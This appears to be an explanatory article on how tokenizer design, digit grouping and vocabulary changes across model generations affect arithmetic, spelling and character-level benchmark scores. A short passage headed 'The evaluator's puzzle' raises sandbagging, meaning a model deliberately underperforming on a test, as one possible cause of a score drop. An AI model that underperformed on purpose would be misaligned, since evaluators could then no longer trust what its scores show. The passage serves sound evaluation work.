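# How tokenizer changes affect arithmetic, spelling and character-level task scores

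## What does a tokenizer do, and what changes when a developer replaces it?

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. The network works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, converts text to numbers and back. The tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are often words, parts of words or groups of digits, and joins the model's output tokens into text. The full list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary.

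Developers sometimes replace the tokenizer between model generations. Scores on arithmetic, spelling and letter counting depend partly on where the tokenizer splits numbers and words, so a new tokenizer can change those scores while the model's general ability stays the same or improves.

### From text to tokens and back

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the token that follows it. Each token also has a number. In the GPT-5 tokenizer, according to Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), " the" is 290 and " token" is 6602, so the network receives the text " the token" as the pair 290, 6602. Developers fix this numbering before they train the network, and training does not change it.

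A model uses token numbers only to look up rows in a table. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains that this embedding table has one row for each vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. For token 6602, the model retrieves row 6602 and passes that vector into the network. The row initially contains no record of the token's spelling. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) notes that a model may therefore have no information about which letters a token contains, unless it can infer them from its training text.

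To produce output, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one output token in standard models. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) trace this loop with a question about the capital of Spain. GPT-4o needs six predictions to produce the answer, "The capital of Spain is Madrid", instead of the 25 it would need letter by letter. Each prediction requires a full run of the network, so this saving is a large part of why developers use tokens. In exchange, the software has to choose from a longer list at each step.

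### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of units in a sample of text. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through it on a corpus of eleven letters:

| Step | Text | Length in tokens | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a a a b d a a a b a c | 11 | 4 |
| Merge "aa" into Z | Z a b d Z a b a c | 9 | 5 |
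| Merge "ab" into Y | Z Y d Z Y a c | 7 | 6 |
| Merge "ZY" into X | X d X a c | 5 | 7 |

At the second merge, "Za" and "ab" are equally frequent, so a real program needs a rule for breaking ties. A developer runs the same merging process on a large sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance.

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. With the toy vocabulary above, "aaab" becomes the single token X, while "aab" becomes Z followed by b, so two strings that differ by one letter share no tokens.

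Building tokens from frequent strings causes more problems for numbers than for words, because how often a number appears in web text has little to do with arithmetic. Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes 127 as one token but 677 as two. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) maps every three-digit string in GPT-3's tokenizer and finds the same inconsistency, with some numbers having their own token while neighbouring numbers are split.

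A pre-tokenization rule splits the text before BPE runs, and BPE may not merge across the splits. The *TokSuite* paper (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), which presents 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, gives the example of "New York": if the rule splits at spaces, the pair can never become one token, however common it is. GPT-4's rule splits digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. The rule only limits how long a group can be, and BPE still determines which groups enter the vocabulary. The *TokSuite* paper describes a case in which the rule yields 123 and 45, but the vocabulary has no entry for 123, so the tokenizer produces 1, 23 and 45. GPT-4's tokenizer avoids this because, as Singh and Strouse report, it has a token for every string of one, two or three digits.

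### One word and one number, cut two ways

The word "strawberry" became the standard example of this problem because, for a time, many models miscounted its r's. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that the GPT-4 tokenizer splits the word into three tokens, numbered 496, 675 and 15717. The table compares this split with that of ByT5, a model that uses one token per byte, and also includes a seven-digit number from Singh and Strouse's arithmetic tests.

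| Text | GPT-4's tokenizer | ByT5's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry | str, aw, berry | s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y |
| 8302080 | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 |

In "strawberry", token 496 contains one r and token 15717 contains two, but the numbers themselves don't show this. Other tokenizers split the word differently. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the typical pieces as "st", "raw" and "berry", which puts the first r in the middle token. Tokenizers differ more on longer words. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" took nine tokens in Claude's tokenizer and five in Gemini's and Grok's.

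Digit grouping is one of the three design choices that most affect arithmetic, spelling and character-level task scores. Single-digit tokenization makes every digit its own token. Three-digit left-to-right grouping takes digits in threes from the front, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Three-digit right-to-left grouping starts from the end and gives 12 and 345, the way people place commas.

Tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 32,016 entries for CodeLlama to 262,144 for Gemma 3. OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary after GPT-4, from 100,277 entries to 200,019 by the University of New Mexico's count. A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so fewer letters become separate tokens.

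The remaining choice is whether to use subwords at all, or to feed the network raw bytes.

### Byte-level BPE and byte-level models

A byte is the basic unit of a text file and has 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter or digit takes one byte, and other characters take up to four.

Byte-level BPE starts from those 256 values and merges them as in the toy example. Its output is ordinary subwords, so models that use it, such as GPT-4, are subword models despite the word "byte" in the method's name. Some other tokenizers start their merges from characters and use bytes only to spell out characters outside their base vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes this feature, which is usually called byte fallback. Common English words never trigger it.

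A byte-level model skips the merging. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level models with a vocabulary of 256 alongside subword models with a vocabulary of 49,152. The byte-level models receive each letter of "strawberry" as a separate token. Some byte-level designs then group several bytes into a patch inside the network to save computation. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares one of these designs with a baseline that is a subword model despite its label, "byte-level BPE".

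### What else a switch changes

A new tokenizer changes where token boundaries fall and how many tokens a given text takes. Several other quantities depend on the token count.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it replaced the tokenizer. Anthropic warned that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, at an unchanged price per token. The programmer Simon Willison tested one long document, the model's system prompt, and counted 7,335 tokens, compared with 5,039 under the old tokenizer, a factor of 1.46 (*Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, 2026).

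Developers usually set the length of training in tokens, so the tokenizer affects how much text a model is trained on. Altıntaş and colleagues gave each of their 14 models the same budget of about 100 billion tokens. That budget covered 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer, 264 gigabytes with GPT-2's, and 477 gigabytes with the most compact tokenizer, which came from the multilingual model XGLM.

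Replacing a tokenizer also changes how much computation a model does per character. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, measured 4.75 bytes per token for the Llama 3 tokenizer on English educational web pages. At that rate, a model processes a passage of 1,000 letters and spaces in about 210 steps, one per token, while a plain byte-level model needs 1,000.

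Replacing the tokenizer can also change the size of the network, since each vocabulary entry needs a row in the embedding table. In the architecture that Gigant and colleagues used, a vocabulary of 35,000 accounts for about 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), or about 2,000 per entry. At that rate, going from 100,000 entries to 200,000 would add about 200 million parameters. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes a set of models that combine the same 24-layer network with 85 different tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer alone made their parameter counts range from 0.98 billion to 1.60 billion.

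Gigant and colleagues simulated these side effects one at a time in a byte-level model of 1.7 billion parameters. Adding embedding parameters improved its predictions only slightly. Training it on four times as much text with the same computation during the first 50,000 steps improved them considerably. The result comes from one model size and measures prediction rather than test scores, but it suggests that evaluators should be more concerned about the amount of training text than the size of the embedding table.

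It also makes it hard to measure a tokenizer effect, meaning the part of a score difference that comes from how text is cut, with data, size and training held fixed. Those can't all be held fixed at once, because one model reads more text if both train on the same number of tokens, and one takes more training steps if both train on the same text. Wang and colleagues show that the choice of what to hold equal can reverse a result. Their byte-level models, which had two training aids that the subword models lacked, predicted text better at equal parameter counts but worse at equal training computation. Altıntaş and colleagues used equal tokens, then retrained four models on equal text as a check, which is probably the best available approach.

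### Why loss per token misleads

Developers track a model's progress by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is therefore zero when *p* is 1 and one bit when *p* is 1/2. The average over all tokens is the loss per token.

That average is useless across tokenizers, because the tokens differ in size. Guessing "berry" in one go is harder than guessing "y" after "berr". The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which no tokenizer can alter:

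$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in bits}}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{token}}$$

*Parameter Golf* (2026), a paper on a contest to train very small models, describes two tokenizers. One has 1,024 entries and averages about 2.4 bytes per token, and the other has 8,192 entries and averages 3.7. Suppose two models, one with each tokenizer, both have a loss of 3 bits per token. Despite their equal loss per token, the second model predicts the text far better, with a loss of 0.81 bits per byte compared with 1.25 for the first.

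Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although researchers often say it is, and *Parameter Golf* does so as well. They consider an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, the model has a loss of 8 bits per token. With the roughly 128,000 entries of Llama 3's tokenizer, it has a loss of about 17. The byte model therefore has the lower loss per token, though neither model has been trained. Dividing by bytes reverses the ranking, because the byte model still scores 8 while the subword model, at 4.75 bytes per token, scores about 3.6. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000.

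A good bits-per-byte figure also does not guarantee good test results. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks across the 85 tokenizers. The strongest link was with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but bits per byte explained less than a tenth of the variation in those scores. Bits per byte is still the better measure of prediction, but an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether a new tokenizer has hurt a model's addition.

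### The evaluator's puzzle

Suppose a company releases a model that beats its predecessor on almost everything but scores lower on a narrow test, such as reversing the letters of a word. Training may have damaged the skill. The model may still have the skill but be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Or the skill may be intact, but the new token boundaries may have made the letters harder to access.

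A single release can raise more than one of these suspicions. Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer, and Anthropic also wrote that it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyberattack abilities. Someone who saw only a lower score on, for example, a code-breaking exercise full of shuffled letters would have to consider both a deliberate cut by the developer and a change in how the letters were tokenized. The score alone would not show whether the ability was lost, hidden or merely obscured by the new token boundaries.

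## How have tokenizers changed from one model generation to the next?

An evaluator who suspects a tokenizer effect first needs to know whether the tokenizer changed, which is hard to find out for some models. In the table below, "disclosed" means the developer released the tokenizer or described its rule. "Inferred" means outsiders worked out the rule by testing the model or inspecting its tokens.

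| Model | Year | Vocabulary size | Digit rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 50,257 | None (plain BPE) | Disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 50,257 | None (plain BPE) | Disclosed |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 256,000 | Single digits | Disclosed |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 2022–2023 | 100,277 | Three digits, left to right | Disclosed |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 2023 | about 32,000 | Single digits | Disclosed |
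| Claude 2.1 | 2023 | about 65,000 | None (plain BPE) | Inferred from its token list |
| Claude 3 | 2024 | Not published | Three digits, right to left | Inferred from truncated replies |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | about 128,000 | Three digits, left to right | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | about 100,000 | Single digits | Disclosed |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200,019 | Three digits, left to right | Disclosed |
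| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Unconfirmed | Three digits, left to right | Inferred, and disputable |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 262,144 | Single digits | Disclosed |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | about 152,000 | Single digits | Disclosed |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | about 200,000 | Three digits, left to right | Disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Single digits | Inferred from its tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | Not published | Not published | Only the change disclosed |
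| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | Not published | Not published | Disclosed as same tokenizer as Fable 5 |

### Irregular numbers in GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI built GPT-2's tokenizer by running BPE on web text without any rule for digits, and used the same vocabulary for GPT-3. Of the first 10,000 integers, 916 have their own token. These include every integer up to 521 and every year from 1930 to 2020, since such strings are common in web text. The tokenizer assembles all other numbers from whatever pieces it has, so neighbouring numbers can split in different places:

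| Number | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 2249 | 2, 249 |
| 2250 | 22, 50 |
| 2251 | 225, 1 |

The first token counts thousands in 2249, hundreds in 2250 and tens in 2251. Nothing in the token itself indicates which of these applies.

Plain BPE remained in use long after GPT-3. Singh and Strouse list it for DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022), Claude 2.1 (2023), and the open model OLMo (2024). Researchers studying arithmetic in such models worked around the problem by putting spaces or commas between digits, which made each digit a separate token.

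### Two ways to make numbers regular

Google built that workaround into PaLM's tokenizer in 2022. A pre-tokenization rule separates all digits, so the model needs only ten number tokens. Meta did the same for Llama 1 and 2, as did Mistral for its 2023 model.

OpenAI chose to group digits in threes from left to right for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This requires 1,110 number tokens, according to Buckley (2024) in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*: 10 for one-digit strings, 100 for two-digit strings and 1,000 for three-digit strings.

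Both rules removed the irregularity, because all numbers of the same length now split in the same places. A nine-digit number takes nine tokens in Llama 2 but only three in GPT-4. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose three-digit tokens to use fewer tokens per number. This way, a model can train on more numerical data with the same number of training tokens, and it needs fewer forward passes to write a number.

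### Llama 3 and the open-weight models

Meta's Llama 1 and 2 split all numbers into individual digits, but Llama 3, released in 2024, groups digits in threes, according to a Hugging Face article. Meta also enlarged the vocabulary from about 32,000 entries to about 128,000. This left more room for three-digit tokens, since 1,110 number tokens would have filled 3.5% of Llama 2's vocabulary but take up less than 1% of Llama 3's. Vocabulary size can't fully explain the change, though, because PaLM and Gemma 3 have about twice as many entries as Llama 3 and still use single digits.

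Anyone who compares Llama 2 with Llama 3 on addition is therefore comparing two digit rules as well as two models.

Not all other open-weight families (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) followed Meta. DeepSeek-V2 kept single-digit tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba as also splitting numbers into single digits. It groups OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with the newer Llama versions, which have tokens for all one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

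OpenAI has been the most consistent of the large developers, keeping the GPT-4 digit rule when it moved to a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries with GPT-4o. A script in the forum thread *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?* uses o200k_harmony, an encoding from the same family, for gpt-oss and lists 199,998 entries before special tokens.

An evaluator can run the released tokenizer for any of these open-weight models on a few numbers and see within a minute how it splits digits, but finding this out for closed models takes more work.

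### Conflicting reports about Gemini

Buckley lists Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models that group digits in threes from left to right. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study of how number formats affect arithmetic, shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro receives every digit as a separate token in expressions such as 922,436.38 + 4,359.

Either Google changed its rule between the two versions or one of these reports is wrong. Buckley's entry looks weaker. Buckley describes a test for Claude but none for Gemini, and also says that Gemma, Google's open-weight family, was already using single digits in 2024. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is more direct, but it doesn't show how later Gemini models split numbers.

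### What outsiders worked out about Claude

The evidence on Claude 2.1 is fairly solid. Singh and Strouse checked which three-digit strings had their own token in its tokenizer and how it split four-digit numbers. They found gaps with no clear pattern, much as in GPT-3. The tokenizer covered more numbers than GPT-3's, probably in part because it had about 65,000 entries instead of 50,000.

The evidence for Claude 3, released in March 2024, is indirect because Anthropic did not publish the tokenizer or announce a new digit rule. According to Buckley, people began to investigate after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made strong claims about Claude's arithmetic on a podcast that April.

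Buckley's test used a setting that limits the length of a reply in tokens. The prompt asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" and nothing else:

| Limit on the reply | Text returned |
|---|---|
| 1 token | nothing |
| 2 tokens | 1 |
| 3 tokens | 1000 |

Raising the limit from two tokens to three added "000" to the reply, so the model wrote 1000 as two tokens, "1" and "000". Left-to-right grouping would have produced "100" first, and single-digit tokens would have produced "10" at a limit of three. The empty reply at a limit of one suggests that an invisible token comes before the number, though Buckley could not explain its purpose.

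The post shows this test for only one number, and plain BPE could have split 1000 in the same place by chance. Buckley's addition tests, in which Claude 3 did well without commas, also fit right-to-left grouping. Right-to-left grouping is a reasonable inference, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

Reddy and colleagues could only count tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), and they report 12 for 922,436.38 + 4,359. That expression has 12 digits and four other symbols, so single-digit tokenization would need at least 16 tokens. Sonnet 4.5 must have grouped some digits together. We can't tell from the count whether it groups them from the left or the right, because the commas already split the numbers into threes.

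### The new Claude tokenizer of 2026

Anthropic disclosed more about its next tokenizer change. In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that an updated tokenizer "improves how the model processes text" and presented the higher token count as a tradeoff for that improvement. It did not explain what had improved or give the vocabulary size or the rule for tokenizing digits.

Willison counted 1.46 times as many tokens, above Anthropic's range of 1.0 to 1.35. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. If Buckley is right about Claude 3, Opus 4.7 can only be the first since then.

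Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June. Anthropic's documentation said that it had a new tokenizer too, which produced about 30% more tokens than the one in Sonnet 4.6. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, counted the tokens in three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in a long Python file:

| Document | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 3,341 |
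| Declaration, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 4,747 |
| Declaration, Mandarin | 3,334 | 3,366 | 3,360 |
| Python file, 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,118 | 56,113 |

Token counts for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 differ by five or six on every document, even though the Python file is about 17 times as long as the English text. If the models used different tokenizers, the difference would almost certainly grow with document length. They probably share one tokenizer, and the small constant difference probably comes from text that Anthropic's software adds to each request.

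The new tokenizer needs 42% more tokens than the old one for English but only 1% more for Mandarin. Under the old tokenizer, the Mandarin declaration took about 42% more tokens than the English one, so the two are now almost equal.

Anthropic seems to have kept this tokenizer for its later models. Fable 5 uses about 1.45 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 for the same prompt, close to Willison's figure for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes in its migration guide that Fable 5 has the same tokenizer as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a week before Opus 4.7, the new tokenizer may have appeared there first.

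The software company Playcode compared token counts with its bills in September 2026 and found no further tokenizer change in Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms this for Fable 5.1, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the tokenizer among the features that match Fable 5. In mid-2026, OpenAI was apparently still using the vocabulary it had introduced with GPT-4o two years earlier.

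Willison's counts are weak evidence of how the new Claude tokenizer handles digits, because the declaration contains few numbers. An evaluator could learn more by pasting a long string of digits into Anthropic's token counter. Single-digit tokenization would give roughly one token per digit, and grouping in threes would give about a third as many. The count would not show whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, since 1000 takes two tokens whether it is split into 100 and 0 or 1 and 000.

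Buckley's test could distinguish the two directions, but it no longer works as described on the newest models. Fable 5.2's reasoning mode is always on, and any reasoning tokens count towards the reply limit, so a limit of two or three tokens could run out before the model writes any of the number.

### Why developers switch

Developers most often change tokenizers to encode the same text in fewer tokens, which makes training and replies cheaper. They usually do this by enlarging the vocabulary, as OpenAI has done twice since GPT-3, which also requires a larger embedding table.

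Developers also change tokenizers to encode other languages more efficiently. Because BPE builds tokens from frequent strings, a sample dominated by English produces long English tokens and breaks other languages into short pieces. In Willison's counts for Sonnet 4.6, the Spanish declaration took 52% more tokens than the English one. A developer can reduce the gap by enlarging the vocabulary or adding more text in other languages to the sample.

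How a tokenizer handles source code matters more as programmers give models whole projects to work on. Playcode found that Claude's current tokenizer produces 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens as GPT's on the same files, with the largest difference on TypeScript.

Customers pay per token, so these ratios affect what they spend. Willison expected Opus 4.7 to cost around 40% more than its predecessor in practice. Anthropic disputed that the total would rise for every task. It reported that Opus 4.7 used its tokens more efficiently on an internal coding test and advised customers to measure the difference on their own work.

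Opus 4.7 doesn't fit the usual pattern, because Anthropic accepted less compression, presumably in exchange for better performance. Shorter English tokens could make individual letters easier for a model to access, which may have been one aim, but Anthropic has not said so.

Dutulescu and colleagues note that three-digit tokens shorten the input and speed up the model, but also require a large vocabulary of number tokens and build in assumptions about how numbers split. Developers have handled this tradeoff in different ways and have not moved steadily towards one rule for splitting numbers.

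In early 2024, Singh and Strouse wrote that most leading models split numbers into single digits, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the main exceptions. By July, after Llama 3 and Claude 3 came out, Buckley wrote that leading models more commonly used three-digit groups, while smaller models typically used single digits. Buckley also expected all future models to group digits from right to left, but a year later OpenAI released gpt-oss with left-to-right grouping, and Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used single digits.

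## Why does the grouping of digits matter for arithmetic?

Digit grouping determines whether the tokens of the numbers being added line up by place value, and how much of the answer a model has to produce in one forward pass. Researchers have evidence that both affect addition, but it is still unclear how much of the harm comes from reading numbers in groups and how much from writing them in groups.

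### Lining up the digits

Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* illustrates the alignment problem with the sum 3789 + 8791 = 12580:

| | Left-to-right grouping | Right-to-left grouping |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | 378, 9 | 3, 789 |
| Second addend | 879, 1 | 8, 791 |
| Answer | 125, 80 | 12, 580 |

Right-to-left grouping suits the way people add on paper. In 3,789 + 8,791, the last tokens give 789 + 791 = 1,580, so the answer ends in 580 and 1 carries to the thousands, where 3 + 8 + 1 = 12. Each token of the answer comes from adding the tokens in the same place, plus any carry.

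Left-to-right grouping splits 3789 + 8791 = 12580 into 378|9 + 879|1 = 125|80. The tokens 378 and 879 count tens, and with the carry from 9 + 1 they add up to 1,258 tens. But the first token of the answer counts hundreds, so the model has to write 125 and leave the 8 for the next token, where it joins the 0 from 9 + 1 to form 80.

When digits are grouped from left to right, a token's place value depends on the length of the number. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) gives the examples 2164, 21645 and 216456, which all begin with the token 216 in GPT-4 and Llama 3. That token counts tens in 2164, hundreds in 21645 and thousands in 216456. The first three-digit token of an *n*-digit number stands for its face value times 10ⁿ⁻³, but the model processes that token before it receives the remaining digits, which determine *n*. With right-to-left grouping, the last token always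 counts units, the one before it thousands, and the one before that millions.

If two addends have the same length, their left-to-right tokens line up with each other. The answer's tokens line up with them too, unless a final carry adds a digit. In 3789 + 1201 = 4990, the answer has four digits like the addends and splits into 499 and 0, directly below 378 and 9. In 3789 + 8791 = 12580, the final carry adds a fifth digit at the front, so the answer splits into 125 and 80, with the boundary shifted by one place. About 60% of sums of two random numbers of equal length gain a digit this way.

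Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 added almost as well with left-to-right as with right-to-left grouping when the answer had as many digits as the longer addend. When the answer was longer than both addends, the model got most problems wrong with left-to-right grouping. The number of carries elsewhere in the sum made no clear difference, so the problem was probably the shift in the answer's group boundaries rather than carrying itself. GPT-3.5 could also add numbers whose groups did not line up, such as a seven-digit and a nine-digit number, provided that the answer's groups lined up with those of one addend.

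The results of a test on Llama 3 are harder to explain by alignment alone. Hugging Face switched the 8-billion-parameter model to right-to-left grouping without retraining it, and compared the two groupings on sums with a final carry. Left-to-right grouping did slightly better when the length of the addends was a multiple of three. Right-to-left grouping did better when the addends were one digit longer, and its advantage was larger when they were two digits longer.

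Alignment should also favour right-to-left grouping when the addends' digit counts are multiples of three. In 999 + 111 = 1110, right-to-left grouping splits the answer into 1 and 110, while left-to-right grouping splits it into 111 and 0, which do not align with the addends. But both rules split the addends identically, so the switch changed only how the answer was grouped. Meta had trained Llama 3 to write answers in left-to-right groups, and this familiarity may have outweighed the benefit of alignment. Singh and Strouse did not test this case on GPT-3.5, because their length-controlled problems had no answers longer than nine digits.

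*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) adds a calculator module to Llama 3.1, which groups digits from the left. The module reads digits from the model's internal state and puts each one in a numbered slot. It had significant problems when a fixed slot held the units digit, because that digit's position within the tokens changes with the length of the number. When the fixed slot held the leading digit instead, the module reached 98% to 99% accuracy.

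Single-digit tokenization avoids misaligned boundaries because each token covers only one place. The model still has to infer which place each digit occupies.

### One of ten outcomes or one of a thousand

Grouping can make addition harder even when the tokens line up. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that researchers have treated tokenization as an input issue and overlooked its effect on what a model has to produce.

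Their example is 347 + 231 = 578. A model with three-digit tokens writes 578 in one forward pass, choosing among 1,000 number tokens. A model with single-digit tokens writes 5, 7 and 8 in three passes, choosing among ten digits each time. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right for the three-digit token and a 1 in 10 chance for each single digit. The chance of guessing the whole answer is the same in both cases, since (1/10)³ = 1/1,000.

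The grouping of digits changes the feedback a model receives during training. A model that writes each digit as its own token receives a separate loss for each one, so a wrong tens digit produces an error signal for that digit. A model that writes 578 as one token receives a single loss, which Baeumel and colleagues say gives no partial credit for correct digits.

When each three-digit group is a single token, training still rewards a model for narrowing down the first two digits. If the correct token is between 570 and 579 and the model spreads its probability evenly over those ten, its loss is 3.3 bits, compared with about 10 bits for spreading it evenly over all 1,000. But the model receives 570 and 579 as separate table entries, so it has to learn from examples that they have two digits in common.

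Writing single digits also gives the model three forward passes to compute the answer, and it can use the digits it has already written. This extra computation could help even if the training feedback were equally informative.

### Separating input from output

A normal language model uses the same tokenizer for reading and writing, which makes it impossible to tell the two effects apart. Baeumel and colleagues separated them by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three-digit addition alone. Each network had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. The team combined two ways of splitting the problem with two ways of splitting the answer:

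| Design | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in, digits out | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 5, 7, 8 |
| Digits in, one token out | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 578 |
| Tokens in, digits out | 347, +, 231, = | 5, 7, 8 |
| Tokens in, one token out | 347, +, 231, = | 578 |

All sums were below 1,000, and the team padded every number to three digits. Token boundaries always lined up, so misalignment cannot explain the results. The training loss covered only the answer.

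In the main experiment, the team also reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This puts the units first, so the model can add from left to right without predicting carries. The team trained each design from 10 random starting points, or seeds, with 18 combinations of training settings, for a total of 720 models.

The table below gives the average accuracy of each design's five best checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on 500 unseen problems.

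| | Writes digits | Writes one token |
|---|---|---|
| Reads digits | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Reads three-digit tokens | 0.986 | 0.853 |

Accuracy dropped substantially only when the model both read and wrote three-digit tokens. Changing only the input lowered accuracy by 0.014, changing only the output lowered it by 0.011, and changing both lowered it by 0.147. These results do not support Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that output grouping drives the differences and input grouping hardly matters. If only the output mattered, the models that read digits and wrote one token should have done about as badly as those that used three-digit tokens throughout, but they scored 0.989 compared with 0.853.

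The team chose these checkpoints to examine the internal states of accurate models, but selecting the best runs hides how often training failed. The training curves across all 10 seeds are better evidence for the output argument. Whichever way they read the problem, models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote one token learned less reliably. However, the main comparison uses a learning rate of 0.0001, and the best checkpoints of both mixed designs came from runs at 0.001, so the curves may not show those designs at their best.

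The other evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to recover information from a network's internal state. Baeumel and colleagues probed for each digit of the answer at the equals sign, just before the model began its output. In models that output one digit at a time, the probes could recover the units digit, which came first in the reversed format, but did little better than chance on the other two. In models that output the whole answer as one token, all three digits were recoverable by the last layer, although a simple probe had some difficulty with the units digit when the input also used three-digit tokens. Input tokenization made little difference to this pattern.

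Models that write single digits do not compute the later digits in advance when the task does not require it. This is more informative than finding that a model about to write 578 as one token has information about all three digits, which is expected. The single-digit result is good evidence that output grouping determines what a network computes in each pass, but it does not show that output grouping causes the differences in accuracy.

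### Normal digit order

People write numbers with the largest place first, so the first digit of an answer can depend on a carry that starts in the units. In 347 + 255 = 602, the carry from the units raises the tens from 9 to 10, and the carry from the tens raises the hundreds from 5 to 6. The model has to write the 6 before the other two digits.

Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order. The selected models that wrote digits all reached 1.000 accuracy. Those that wrote one token averaged 0.957 if they read digits and 0.899 if they read three-digit tokens. Here the accuracies do fit the output argument, though input grouping still mattered among the models that wrote one token.

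The probes now found some information about later digits in the models that wrote digits, as shown by these accuracies for the final layer, where chance is about 0.10:

| | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Reads three-digit tokens | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

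The loss at the first digit rewards only that digit, but the model can't get it right consistently without information about the carry. Baeumel and colleagues therefore distinguish what training rewards at each step from what the task requires. They suggest that skills the task requires but training doesn't directly reward may be less robust, because a model acquires them only as a by-product.

The table also shows a large effect of input grouping. The models in both rows wrote single digits, but the probes recovered the later digits far more often from models that read three-digit tokens. The claim that internal states depend mainly on output grouping holds for the reversed order but not for the order people and language models normally use.

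### How far the small experiment goes

Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three-digit addition in very small models and can't predict how large the effect is in commercial models. They also studied only standard training, in which each output token has its own loss. Developers now train models further with rewards for whole solutions and let them write out intermediate steps before answering, and both practices change how much a model has to resolve in one pass. Finally, when a probe fails to recover a digit, the information may still be present.

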